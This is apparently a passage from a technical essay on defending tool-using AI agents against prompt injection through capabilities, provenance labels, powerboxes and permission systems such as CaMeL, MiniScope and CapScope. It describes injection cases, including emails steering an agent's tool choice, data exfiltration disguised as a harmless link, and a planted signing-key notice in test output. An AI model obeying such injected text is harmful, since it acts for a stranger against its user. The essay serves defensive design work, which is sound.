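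An injection can still steer the agent towards the wrong value among those that ROPE's rule accepts. The check also rejects correct values that the agent worked out itself, because they appear in no accepted text. And it rejects the address in Bob's message if the message is in a shared file that anyone can edit, even if nobody has tampered with it.

The planning problem is harder for agents that operate a computer, because they have to look at the screen to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to such agents but replaces CaMeL's policies on labels with redundant checks and restrictions on calls to the quarantined model.

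### Labels that spread

Software that tracks data through an ordinary program can follow each value from one memory location to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a language model leaves no such trail when it rewrites outside text, summarises it or uses it to choose a tool. The safe assumption is that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote. Under that assumption, one message from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted.

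In the FIDES experiments, Costa and colleagues added policies to an ordinary agent without hiding untrusted text from it, and its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of these losses, but an agent that cannot see the text may judge badly. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates but not descriptions. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password, which AgentDojo scored as a success even though the agent had not read what the payment was for.

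### Writing the policies

Somebody has to decide which sources to trust, who may read what, and which arguments matter. Willison quotes CaMeL's creators as acknowledging that users must write and maintain these policies and may tire of approval requests. Good defaults would help, but some tasks conflict with any safe rule. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, another system with strict policies, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, and that CaMeL completed 7 under the latter conditions. TypeGuard's creators concluded that many of the tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow.

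A policy that treats each argument separately can be less obstructive. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to copy tables from two PDFs into spreadsheets and report the result in a named GitHub repository. The policy lets the PDFs fill the spreadsheet cells but not supply the repository's name. Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events from several benchmarks through a checker with such rules, and it accepted no unsafe action. When the checker treated all sources as equally trusted, it accepted 94% of the actions it should have refused. They have not yet tested the system against live attacks.

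Private information can leak even when the monitor blocks a call. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the quarantined model's answer depends on private notes, and the monitor correctly blocks the call that would send it. An attacker who can see the blocked call's arguments still learns about the notes. Showing only the name of the blocked tool avoids this.

### False text without a tool call

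Labels govern tool calls, but a summary can do harm just by being read. Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver it. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original AgentDojo tests was of this kind. The agent had quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Ma and colleagues state that ROPE is not meant to prevent misleading replies.

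Willison described a worse possibility in 2023. The quarantined model could encode Alice's private data as a block of meaningless-looking characters and tell her to paste it into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey, so that she would leak the data herself. Willison usually distrusts AI filters but thought one might be useful here, because an unnecessary warning does little harm.

A false summary can also make the labels wrong. Suppose a stranger's email leads the quarantined model to report that Alice's landlord has a new bank account. If Alice copies the account number into her next request, the runtime will record her as its source.

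## Which attacks references stop and which they leave

*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) presents Skillware, a framework for giving agents tools, and claims that it "eliminates" the confused deputy by replacing ambient authority with capability-based security. In the paper's example, an agent receives an email with instructions to export a company's confidential executive mail to an outside address. An agent without a reference to that mail can't export it. But an agent used to handle the mail must hold such a reference, so the claim is too strong for that agent.

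Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* that capabilities in a very small programming language stop an attacker who supplies the deputy's target, but not one who influences how the deputy uses a reference it already holds.

### When a program is free of confused deputies

In this language, each memory location has an owner with a rank, and code may write to a location only if the code's rank is at least as high as the owner's. The examples here need only two ranks, low for the attacker and high for the deputy. A program is a series of pieces of code that run in order, each at its own rank. One piece is a gap that the attacker can fill with any code. The attacker wants to change certain locations, called the protected locations.

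Let *V*(*a*, *r*) be the value left in location *r* after the whole program has run with attacker code *a* in the gap. Let *D*(*a*, *r*) be the value left in *r* when *a* runs alone, with only the attacker's authority. Both runs start from the same memory. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every *a* and every protected *r*, at least one of these conditions holds:

- **No control:** *V*(*a′*, *r*) = *V*(*a*, *r*) for every attacker code *a′*.
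- **Direct write:** *D*(*a″*, *r*) = *V*(*a*, *r*) for some attacker code *a″*.

The definition requires that either the attacker cannot affect the final value or the attacker could have put that value there without a deputy. Rajani and colleagues believe this was the first formal definition of the problem. Hardy's compiler does not meet the requirement. The attacker has some control over the billing file, because different source programs leave different contents in it, but cannot write to it directly.

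The definition covers only runs that finish. A system that halts an attack partway therefore counts as safe, and so would one that halted every program. An injected message that merely stops Alice's agent from working is not a confused deputy attack under this definition.

### Four ways to misuse a deputy

The deputies below are simplified from the paper's first four examples. The attacker can write to `request`, `form`, `flag` and `slot`, but not to `record`.

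```
Chosen target:     target = read(request)      the attacker put a reference here
                   write compile(read(form)) to target

Value:             write read(form) to record

Branch:            if read(flag):  write 41 to record
                   otherwise:      write 42 to record

Stored reference:  target = read(slot)         already refers to record
                   write read(form) to target
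```

The chosen-target attack is the one Hardy described. With ordinary access checks, the attacker can put a reference to `record` in `request`, and the deputy's high rank lets the write go ahead. With capabilities, code can never obtain a reference to a location it isn't allowed to write, so the attacker has no reference to `record` to pass on and the attack fails.

An agent can be attacked with a file path in an email. In *String processing errors*, Karp (2026) relays the example of a model that writes the path "/data/../etc/passwd". A check that the path begins with "/data" passes, but the operating system opens the password file because ".." means "go up one folder". If the agent instead held a reference to one folder, with a method that only adds files there, a stranger could put any path in the email, but none would give the agent a reference to the password file.

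In the value attack, the deputy's own code contains the reference to `record`, and the attacker supplies only the value the deputy writes there. Rajani and colleagues compare this to an SQL injection that reaches a database through a web server. If an agent properly holds an object that can refund a customer, the customer could attack it this way by claiming 80 in a message for damage worth 8.

In the branch attack, the deputy can write only 41 or 42, both of which its programmer chose, but the attacker determines which. Similarly, a support agent might hold one object that pays a refund and another that sends the case to a member of staff. An attacker could lead the model to choose the refund by writing that a manager has already reviewed the case.

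In the stored-reference attack, `slot` contains a reference to `record` before anything runs. The attacker can overwrite `slot` but can't take the reference out and use it. The attacker doesn't need to, because the deputy will fetch the reference and write the attacker's value through it. Similarly, an agent might keep a reference to "the current output folder" in its memory between tasks. If last week's task left that reference pointing to the board's folder, the agent could save a stranger's text there this week.

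Capabilities prevent the chosen-target attack, which Rajani and colleagues call explicit designation because the deputy gets the reference from the attacker. They don't prevent the value, branch and stored-reference attacks, which involve implicit designation. In these attacks, the deputy already has the reference, in its code or in memory, and the attacker influences what happens to the thing it refers to.

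### What each defence guarantees

The paper's alternative is provenance tracking, a family of methods that includes CaMeL's labels. Each value's label is the lowest rank among the owners of the locations the program read to compute it. A constant in the deputy's code gets the highest label. Let *t* be the label of the reference *r* that the deputy is about to use, *v* the label of the value it is about to write, and *O*(*r*) the rank of the owner of *r*. Under explicit provenance, the write goes ahead only if *t* ⊓ *v* ≥ *O*(*r*), where ⊓ takes the lower of two ranks.

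That rule stops the value attack because *v* is low, and the stored-reference attack because both labels are low. It misses the branch attack because 41 and 42 are constants. Full provenance adds a label *b* for the decisions that led the program to this point and requires *t* ⊓ *v* ⊓ *b* ≥ *O*(*r*). When the deputy reads `flag` to choose a branch, *b* drops to low until the branch ends and the system refuses both writes.

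| Attack | Agent version | Access checks alone | Capabilities | Explicit provenance | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen target | A file path in an email | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Value | A false refund amount | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Branch | Text that steers the choice between two tools | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| Stored reference | A reference left in memory | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |

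Rajani and colleagues also worked out when each defence stops every attack. For capabilities, they require that no high-ranked code start with a reference to a protected location that the attacker can't write, and that memory contain no such reference. These conditions make the proof easy, because a deputy that never holds a reference to `record` can never write to it. But they also rule out nearly every useful deputy. Hardy's compiler, for example, could not keep its statistics. The researchers concede that the restrictions leave the language "useless for almost all practical purposes".

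Explicit provenance needs slightly weaker conditions. It allows dangerous references in memory that the attacker can write, because anything the deputy reads from there gets a low label. It still needs the condition on the deputy's code, because without it both the value attack and the branch attack would be possible, and explicit provenance stops only the value attack.

Full provenance needs no conditions on the code or the memory. Rajani and colleagues prove this by showing that full provenance enforces non-interference, a stronger property under which nothing the attacker controls can affect any location above the attacker's rank.

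Each defence also halts some harmless programs or fails to cover them. A deputy that always writes the number 1 to `record` is safe from everyone, but the theorem for capabilities doesn't cover it, because its code contains the reference. Capabilities allow a program to copy a number from a lower-ranked location to a higher-ranked one, but both kinds of provenance tracking halt it, even when there is no attacker. Full provenance also halts a program that reads a lower-ranked setting to choose between two constants, which explicit provenance allows. A strict provenance rule could stop a company's agent from copying a customer's new telephone number from a web form into the customer database.

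Some influence is legitimate, so programmers need a way to permit it. In the paper's version of the compiler story, customers pay more to compile longer source programs, and the compiler writes each charge to the billing file. Customers therefore influence a file they can't write to themselves. A programmer can mark the code that calculates the charge as endorsed, to declare that it is meant to act on the customer's input. The definition then applies only to stretches of the program without endorsed code, and the provenance check skips endorsed writes. All three theorems, including the one for full provenance, exclude endorsed code, so they offer no protection if the formula for the charge is wrong.

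Whether full provenance stops Hardy's attack depends on how much code the programmer endorses. In the paper's example, the line that writes the compiled program is not endorsed, so the attack fails. If the programmer carelessly endorsed the whole compiler, the attack would work, because the paper builds its provenance rules on ordinary access checks. Capabilities would still stop it, since the customer would have no reference to the billing file. This is a good reason to use references and provenance together, as TACIT does.

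### A model that chooses from a list

Rajani and colleagues did not write about language models, so the next step is an inference from their definitions and not one of their theorems. Suppose an agent works from a C-list, and the model selects each target by writing a number. A stranger's email can't add an entry to the list, which disposes of explicit designation. But the email can still say "save this in the payroll folder", and if the payroll folder is item 4, the model may write 4. In effect, the agent runs this program:

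```
choice, text = what the model writes after reading the email
if choice = 1:  write text to item 1
if choice = 2:  write text to item 2
...
```

This attack combines the value attack with a branch attack that has more branches. The C-list has made explicit designation implicit. References limit the damage because the model can reach only what is on the list, but they don't remove the confusion about whose purpose an action serves.

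References give less protection against redirected files when the assistant holds references to more folders. The assistant that files three invoices has a reference to only one folder, so no email can make it file them elsewhere. An assistant with a separate reference to each of Alice's 200 folders uses only references and has no ambient authority, but a stranger who can persuade the model can still choose any of those folders. For choosing where to file something, this assistant is hardly safer than one that writes folder names.

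In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked colleagues on a mailing list whether anyone had proved that a capability system can't contain a confused deputy. William Leslie answered that it can, if the deputy lists the capabilities it holds and lets the client choose among them. Leslie added that a deputy is safe if it uses a reference the client provides, because the client must already have had that authority. A programmer can avoid the mistake of offering such a list in an ordinary program, but an agent is useful largely because it chooses what to act on after reading what people have written to it.

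*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other ways agents differ from Hardy's case. The deputy's decisions depend on the wording of a prompt and are partly random, and authority passes through a chain of people, runtimes, sub-agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside a document rather than as a call to the deputy, so there may be no identifiable client whose references the agent could use. A supplier who emails an invoice has no reference to Alice's accounts folder and shouldn't have one.

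Miller replied to Karp that a deputy which uses only references to designate things is not vulnerable, but that many normal deputies fail this "severe restriction" even in capability systems. Most of them are safe anyway, though this argument can't prove it. Miller's rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it doesn't use rights amplification, which means combining two references to gain a power that neither gives alone. For formal proofs, Miller pointed to Fred Spiessens's thesis, and Karp found the argument he wanted in section 8.1.

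A support agent that handles refunds fails the strict condition when its code turns an order number, which is a name, into a refund object. After that, the agent satisfies the condition, but a false amount still gets through.

### Whether these are all confused deputies

Karp could reply that a false amount doesn't make the refund agent a confused deputy, because his definition requires the deputy to use its permissions on a resource that someone else designated. The agent's programmers designated the customer, and the attacker supplied only a number. By that definition, capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack in the table, and the value attack is some other kind of fault. Miller made a related remark in the same exchange, that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy".

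Two papers on agents use definitions that differ from both Karp's and Rajani's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permission to access something its logged-in user may not. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, which are in a personnel database that the agent may read but the employee may not. This definition covers reading, which Rajani and colleagues leave out. It doesn't cover an attack in which a stranger's email makes Alice's agent send out her bank statement, because Alice may read the statement herself.

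*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem by four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. This is close to Hardy's story, but it also includes behavior that was intended. Whenever a customer ran Tymshare's compiler, it wrote to the statistics file, as the staff intended, although customers could not write to that file themselves. Rajani's definition has the same problem wherever the statistics depend on the customer's program, and handles it by endorsement.

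So part of the disagreement is about what "confused deputy" means. The narrow definition helps a programmer see which faults references will fix, but it doesn't help a shop that has refunded 80 for damage worth 8. A vendor who claims to have eliminated the confused deputy should say which definition applies.

### Splitting the deputy

The object-capability side has a better reply than narrowing the definition. If a program that reads hostile text shouldn't be trusted with a sensitive reference, a designer can split the deputy into one part that reads the text and holds nothing sensitive, and another that holds the reference and never receives the text. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents that delegate work, supports the premise by treating any model that has read tool output, memory or a message as hostile by default.

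Consider a customer who falsely reports that an item costing 80 arrived broken. The shop's refund object can pay only this customer, once, up to 80. Four arrangements are possible, the last three of them split:

| Arrangement | What the complaint can influence | Most that a false complaint can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads the complaint and holds the refund object | Whether the shop pays, and how much | 80 |
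| A reader sends an amount to a separate payer | Whether the shop pays, and how much | 80 |
| The reader sends "broken", "missing" or "other", and the payer takes the price from the order | Whether the shop pays | 80 |
| The payer also needs a warehouse record that the item came back broken | Whether the shop opens a case | 0 |

The split achieves almost nothing if the reader sends the payer an amount. The payer never reads the complaint, but the false number still passes through to the refund object, just as `form` does in the value attack. Restricting the reader to three answers removes the customer's control over the amount, but it doesn't stop the branch attack, because the customer can still get the reader to answer "broken". In both cases the refund object sets the limit of 80, so the shop would have that limit without the split. A ceiling in Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate would also provide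 it.

Only the warehouse record removes the attack, because the decision then no longer depends on the complaint. The shop would have to refuse customers whose broken items aren't worth posting back, or have staff look at photographs. Many shops would rather pay small claims on the customer's word. In the 2016 paper's terms, such a shop endorses the line of code that turns "broken" into a payment.

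The split is still worth having. A payer often holds references to many orders, and a complaint about one order can't affect the others, even if it deceives the reader. The split also leaves very little code to endorse. A programmer can check a rule that maps three words to a payment, and an accountant can estimate how much the rule will lose to false claims. Neither could say much about a model that reads free text and pays what seems right.

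Splitting a deputy into separate agents fails if the agents talk to each other in ordinary language. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example. Alice authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a separate finance agent without mentioning that it was only supposed to read the inbox. The finance agent has a valid credential and pays. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but not that a stranger's message caused the call. The agent that read the message held no payment credential, but the hostile instruction still reached the finance agent in a form that it would obey.

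A numbered menu of requests between the two agents would help. But a stranger may be able to choose any item that the reader is allowed to choose, so the designer still has to decide whether to permit each one.

### From the small language to real systems

The language in the 2016 paper has memory locations but no objects with methods. A reference lets code write either any value to a location or none. In practice, capability programmers would wrap `record` in an object that accepted only sensible values, as the refund object accepts only amounts up to its ceiling. The paper has no such wrappers and no revocation. Its capability system also checks every value against a central policy, so that code never receives a reference it isn't supposed to have. An E program runs no such check. Rajani and colleagues liken this check to the security membrane in the Firefox browser, which filters objects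 that pass between websites.

These differences don't make the strong claim for capabilities true, because the counterexamples are simple enough for any practical system to express. A program that copies a form into a record will copy a false value whether or not the language has objects. Wrappers can narrow the range of false values, sometimes until none worth sending remain, but they can't distinguish a false claim for 80 from a true one.

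The favourable result for full provenance needs more caution, because a proof about a small language may not hold for a larger one. In the calculus the attacker's code runs once, in its gap, whereas an agent alternates between reading and acting. The system also raises the branch label again when a branch ends. A conversation with a language model has no such point, so one hostile message would keep the label low until a new conversation begins. Full provenance, strictly applied, would then refuse every protected action that the programmer had not endorsed.

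*Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the formal work to programs that pass functions to each other across a network. In its example, a currency exchange accepts an order together with a function for collecting the customer's payment. The exchange looks up the rate, calls the function to collect the money, and then pays the customer. An attacker supplies the exchange's own payment function instead, so the exchange pays out money when it should be collecting it. Similar attacks on smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, have cost millions of dollars.

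This is Hardy's attack again, with a function in place of a file name. Capabilities would prevent it if the attacker could not obtain the exchange's payment function. But Ren and colleagues assume that anyone can call any function, as is common on public networks. They also assume that the attacker lies about what a function does and that no shared runtime constrains the attacker, so the exchange can't learn anything reliable by inspecting the function when it arrives. Instead, the exchange's code, which is honest, marks its call to the function as coming from an untrusted context. The payment function is also honest code and accepts only calls from trusted contexts, so it refuses this one.

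Ren and colleagues proved in Lean that such checks exclude confused deputy attacks, even when the attacker ignores every rule of the language. They showed that an attacker who obeys the rules could bring about anything an unrestricted attacker can. They also proved the converse. A check that refused every call would satisfy the first result but not the converse, because it would stop rule-abiding programs from doing what they could do before.

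Ren and colleagues summarise the 2016 paper as showing that only full provenance prevents confused deputy attacks, which slightly overstates the result. Rajani and colleagues proved that full provenance is sufficient but didn't prove it necessary, and they gave conditions under which capabilities suffice. The two teams agree on the main point, that a defence must track influence through decisions as well as data. They also agree that programs need exceptions. Ren and colleagues write that endorsement "carries some danger" but that software can't do without it, since even an ordinary application must be able to affect the operating system's protected data.

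Their method requires honest code to pass a type checker, and nobody can type-check a language model. They mention the Model Context Protocol as a setting where such attacks arise, but to apply their method there, one would have to treat a model that has read outside text as part of the attacker, as *DelegateGuard* does. Ordinary code in the runtime could then enforce the rules on the model's requests.

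Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, tracks authority instead of information. Gallo represents a run as a graph in which each event has arrows from its causes, and the four attacks as paths through that graph. The attacker's request may reach the deputy's action through a transferred reference, a value, a branch or something stored in memory. In each case the request is a cause of the action, however much time passes in between. An ordinary event can have only authority that all its causes share, so *C*(*e*) ⊆ *C*(*p*) for every cause *p* of event *e*, where *C*(*e*) is the authority available at *e*.

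This excludes any action the requester had no authority to cause, provided the graph includes every cause. Gallo adds that it neither proves nor replaces the 2016 theorem. For example, the rule would still allow a false claim for 80 from a customer entitled to a refund of up to 80, because every cause carries enough authority. Full provenance would stop that refund, since the customer influenced the amount.

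The rule is also restrictive. When Alice asks her assistant to file an invoice, the filing has two causes, her request and the supplier's message. Her request carries authority over the accounts folder, but the message carries only the authority to send mail to Alice. These authorities don't overlap, so an ordinary event could not file the invoice. Gallo's solution is to have somebody explicitly authorise the combination, which serves much the same purpose as endorsement. Alice's request would have to serve as that authorisation, and somebody would have to decide what it covers.

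## Who decides which references an agent gets and passes on

Before the assistant could file Alice's three invoices, somebody had to pick out three messages from 20,000. An agent that holds only references can be no safer than the choice of which references it gets, and building the agent around references doesn't determine who makes that choice. In *Anyone aware of this project?* (2026), a thread on a capability mailing list, one participant complained that a capability system with no component to decide what each user and program gets "is not a real system, it is hand-wavy".

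### The powerbox

Capability programmers first met this problem on desktop computers. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) use the card game Solitaire as an example. On a conventional system, the game runs with all of the user's authority, although it needs little more than a file to save the score in. If a corrupted copy had access only to that file, it could report a false score or fail to run, which would be annoying but not a threat.

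A word processor can't work from such a short fixed list, because nobody knows in advance which documents its user will want. The paper argues that the least authority a program needs becomes clear only when a request arrives, either from a person using the screen or from another object.

A powerbox grants access at that moment. To the user it looks like an ordinary file chooser, the window for picking a file to open. On a conventional desktop the program draws that window itself and could open any of the user's files without it. *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, a 2005 post to a list for developers of Linux desktop software, explains the alternative:

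1. The program starts without access to the user's documents. To open one, it sends a request to the powerbox.
2. The powerbox, a separate program that the system trusts, shows the user's files in its own window. The requesting program can't type or click there.
3. The user picks a file.
4. The powerbox gives the program the file's name and the right to access that file.

Only the user can enter a choice in the window, so the system can tell the user's requests from the program's. This requires the window system to keep programs from faking one another's input, but the common window systems of the time largely relied on programs not to do so.

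Two early systems, CapDesk and Polaris, worked this way. Miller's thesis describes CapDesk as a virus-safe desktop written in E and credits Marc Stiegler as the main developer of both. In *Announce*, Seaborn (2005) released a powerbox for Gtk, a toolkit that many Linux programs use to draw their windows. It replaced the standard file chooser, and users would see no difference. It still supplied file names instead of references because existing programs expected names. *Re: Call-return interface for file choosers?*, a follow-up post, explains that references would be better in the long run because they make it easier to determine when one program should pass its access on to another.

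Browsers now use much the same idea when a web page needs a file from the user's computer. Chromium's *Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features*, guidance for the browser's developers, advises against showing a permission prompt before a file chooser. The extra prompt adds little security, since the user grants permission by choosing the file.

### From a click to a sentence

Alice can use an agent in the same way by attaching a document to her request. The runtime puts a reference to that document in the agent's table and doesn't have to interpret anything.

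More often Alice would write something like "reply to the latest email about next week's event". This describes one message, but someone has to search the mailbox to find it, and she wanted the agent to do that. When a user clicks on a file, the program receives that file without any search.

Some written requests are almost as specific as a click. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes deriving permission for particular operations from the wording of a task, so that "transfer $100 to Bob" would permit only that transfer. The runtime would still have to identify which Bob the user meant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that dividing a request into such permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include requests for more than the user intended.

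A powerbox therefore works for whatever the user attaches or names exactly. For everything else, the runtime has to turn the user's words into references. It can ask the user again, apply a rule somebody wrote for that kind of task, or have a model propose the references.

### Asking the user

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the permission prompts of mobile phones to agents. The system sits between the agent and services such as Gmail, and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan listing its intended tool calls. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan and asks the user for any that are missing. The user can allow each permission once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope then checks every call against what the user allowed.

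MiniScope uses the permissions that each service already offers, each of which covers a group of operations. It ranks one permission above another if the first allows everything the second does and more. Finding the smallest set of permissions is not trivial, because they overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available under more than one permission.

Choosing the narrowest permission for each operation separately can allow more operations than necessary. Suppose a plan needs operations *a* and *b*. Permission P allows *a* and one other operation, Q allows *b* and a different one, and R allows *a*, *b* and one other. P and Q are the narrowest permissions for *a* and *b* respectively, but together they allow four operations, whereas R alone allows three. MiniScope chooses the set of permissions that minimises the sum of *c*(*v*)*x*(*v*) over all permissions *v*, where *c*(*v*)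 is the number of operations *v* allows and *x*(*v*) is 1 if the set includes *v* and 0 if not. At least one chosen permission must cover each planned call.

A formula that counts operations treats two permissions as equal if each allows three, even if one includes deletion and the other allows only reading. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope settles such choices with its cost model but does not discuss whether the best answer is unique.

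Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications and compared MiniScope's answers with those of language models given the same plans. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set of permissions in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's permissions allowed 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and Qwen3's allowed 2.19 times as many. The comparison favours MiniScope because its own formula defined the right answer, but ordinary code should still do this arithmetic. MiniScope adds only 1–6% to the running time.

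Using the same method, Zhu and colleagues found six cases of excessive permissions among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, although its advertised read-only functions needed permissions covering only 32.

MiniScope minimises the permissions for the agent's plan but cannot determine whether the plan is what the user wanted. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to answer an email about next week's event, and the agent gets permission to read mail. The email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, so the agent submits a new plan to send and delete mail. MiniScope then prompts the user for full access to Gmail, and the user refuses.

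The attack fails because the user notices it. But the agent did need permission to send the reply, so a user who expected a permission request could easily agree. Once the user agrees, MiniScope lets the agent write to anyone, because its permissions are much broader than references to one message or one recipient. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope does not stop an attacker who changes a call's arguments within a granted permission.

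### How often people have to answer

Zhu and colleagues kept the permissions broad deliberately. They expect that people asked about every message and recipient would start approving everything without reading.

To estimate the burden of confirmation, the researchers used a language model to generate about 500 Gmail requests covering three months, and simulated several kinds of user. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user, or about one to three times a day for a single service. A simulated user with some awareness of security had to answer four times as often when the system asked about each operation separately. The paper cites earlier studies that reported confirmation rates of 10–20% for agents that operate websites and screens, and 30–60% for sensitive work such as clinical tasks.

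These rates measure how often a system interrupts its user, not how carefully the user reads the prompt. MiniScope's simulation had no human participants, but many real users of the GitHub agent chose "Always Allow". In the simulation, a user who always chose that option stopped seeing prompts after the first few requests, once the agent had every permission it used. From then on, each new task started with permissions left over from old ones, which is the arrangement capabilities were supposed to replace.

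A powerbox avoids much of this because the user has to pick a file anyway. A prompt that only offers "allow" or "refuse" adds a step to the task, and pressing "allow" is the quickest way past it.

### A rule for each kind of task

A company can decide once which references an agent gets for a type of work, instead of asking every time. In *DelegateGuard*, a trusted component called the adapter has a template for each type of work, and a hostile document can't change these templates. The template for summarising a contract lets an agent read the confidential clauses and send a summary to the user. The template for scheduling lets it put a list of attendees in the company's internal calendar.

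In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan outlines a variant that combines an upper limit for each job role, a classifier that identifies the current task, and a list of combinations that no agent may hold. The classifier makes the scheme more flexible, but it can also misclassify a request.

*DelegateGuard* tests what happens when a template is wrong. With the narrowest templates, none of 45 scripted attacks succeeded. When the researchers added one outside web address to the permitted destinations, as somebody might for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded. When they left out the permission to transmit data, the system blocked all 45 legitimate actions. People would notice the missing permission on the first day, but they might not notice the extra address until an attacker used it.

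Templates suit payroll, scheduling and other work that repeats. Alice asks her personal assistant for something different each time, and most of her requests have no template.

### When the model proposes its own permissions

A model can read any request and suggest what access the request needs. But once the model has read a stranger's text, that text may determine what it suggests, which is why Mellafe Zuvic bars model output from ScopeGate's policies. The same problem arises in MiniScope's email example, where a model that had read the hostile line produced the second plan and only the user could stop it.

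One way to avoid this problem is to have the model propose the agent's permissions before it reads anything hostile, as Progent does for its first policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies this to coding agents with a system called CapScope. In a separate call, a model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed upper limit before the agent can open any file. Nothing the agent reads afterwards can raise the limit, although CapScope can let the user approve an addition.

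CapScope also divides permissions among several agents. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to failing tests, and one agent runs the tests while another edits the code. An attacker has altered a test so that it prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a new key to paste into the source. The task requires permission to edit source files, so a single policy shared by all the agents would allow the change. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the notice can run tests but cannot edit anything.

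The researchers planted attacks in five small Python repair tasks and compared four arrangements, with 75 runs of each. All used the model Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Permissions | Runs in which the injected action happened | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, written before reading | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
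| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The third arrangement also avoids the circularity, but the attack still worked in 33 runs. Most of the improvement came with the separate permissions. A policy for the whole task often had to allow the injected actions, because they were ordinary ones such as writing to a project file. CapScope took longer partly because models kept retrying after a refusal.

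All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that coding agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed. A grant may be wider than the subtask needs, such as a whole directory instead of one file. Hostile text may also influence the subtask that the coordinating agent writes, and therefore the permissions it requests for a helper. In that case, the text again helps determine the permissions meant to contain it, but the fixed limit still restricts them.

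An early guess can also be too narrow. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the prediction had left out permission to edit the file with the bug. This is a minor drawback for small repairs, but it would occur more often in a long task whose needs emerge along the way. The method also relies on input free of malicious instructions. File names can contain such instructions, which the tests didn't cover, and Alice may paste a stranger's text into her request.

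Like many systems that use the word "capability", CapScope checks names against a list of permitted paths and commands, and the model still writes the names. The same early proposal could be used to fill a C-list, the list of capabilities an agent holds.

### Letting the model propose within the user's choices

Zheng and colleagues let the model make proposals at any time but limit what those proposals can contain. Their system, IntentCap, issues a "lease", a short-lived permission that specifies the operation, its target and arguments, how often the agent may use the lease, when it expires and whether the agent may delegate it.

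Each part of a lease must come from the right source. The user supplies the goal, the chosen files, the permitted destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure. A tool's description supplies the form of the call, and the results of earlier calls supply observed values. An untrusted model assembles the lease, and a short program checks it. In the example of the PDFs and the named GitHub repository, the checker searches for the repository's name in the user's message and rejects a lease for any other repository.

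The checker accepted no unsafe action in a replay that included 3,746 events posing a security risk. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set and passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks against known correct answers. When it treated the two sources in any one of three pairs as interchangeable, it accepted 43% to 50% of the actions it should have refused. A checker that tested values but not their sources accepted all seven violations in seven multi-step workflows written for this test.

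Those results are good evidence for the rule about sources. They are weaker evidence that IntentCap can interpret ordinary requests, because it takes the user's authority from structured parts of the message, such as selected files and named destinations. In effect, the user has already made the choice that a powerbox would record, and the model only narrows it. If Alice writes "send this to whoever needs it", IntentCap has no destination to copy and must refuse or ask her.

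### Lending a calendar

An agent may delegate part of its work to another agent. Suppose Alice's planning agent uses a booking agent to arrange a dental appointment. The planner's table has two entries, item 1 for Alice's calendar and item 2 for the booking agent. The pseudocode shows one way for the runtime to lend the booking agent access to the calendar, using the revocable forwarder from the folder example.

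```
makeBookable(calendar, week):
    booked = false
    return an object with
        freeTimes():     return the free times in that week
        book(start, end, title):
            if booked:                                  fail
            if start to end is not free in that week:   fail
            calendar.add(start, end, title)
            booked = true

lend(table, item, recipient, week):
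    calendar = table[item]              no such entry: fail
    agent    = table[recipient]         no such entry: fail
    loan, switch = makeRevocable(makeBookable(calendar, week))
    add loan to agent's own table and tell agent its number
    add switch to table and return its number

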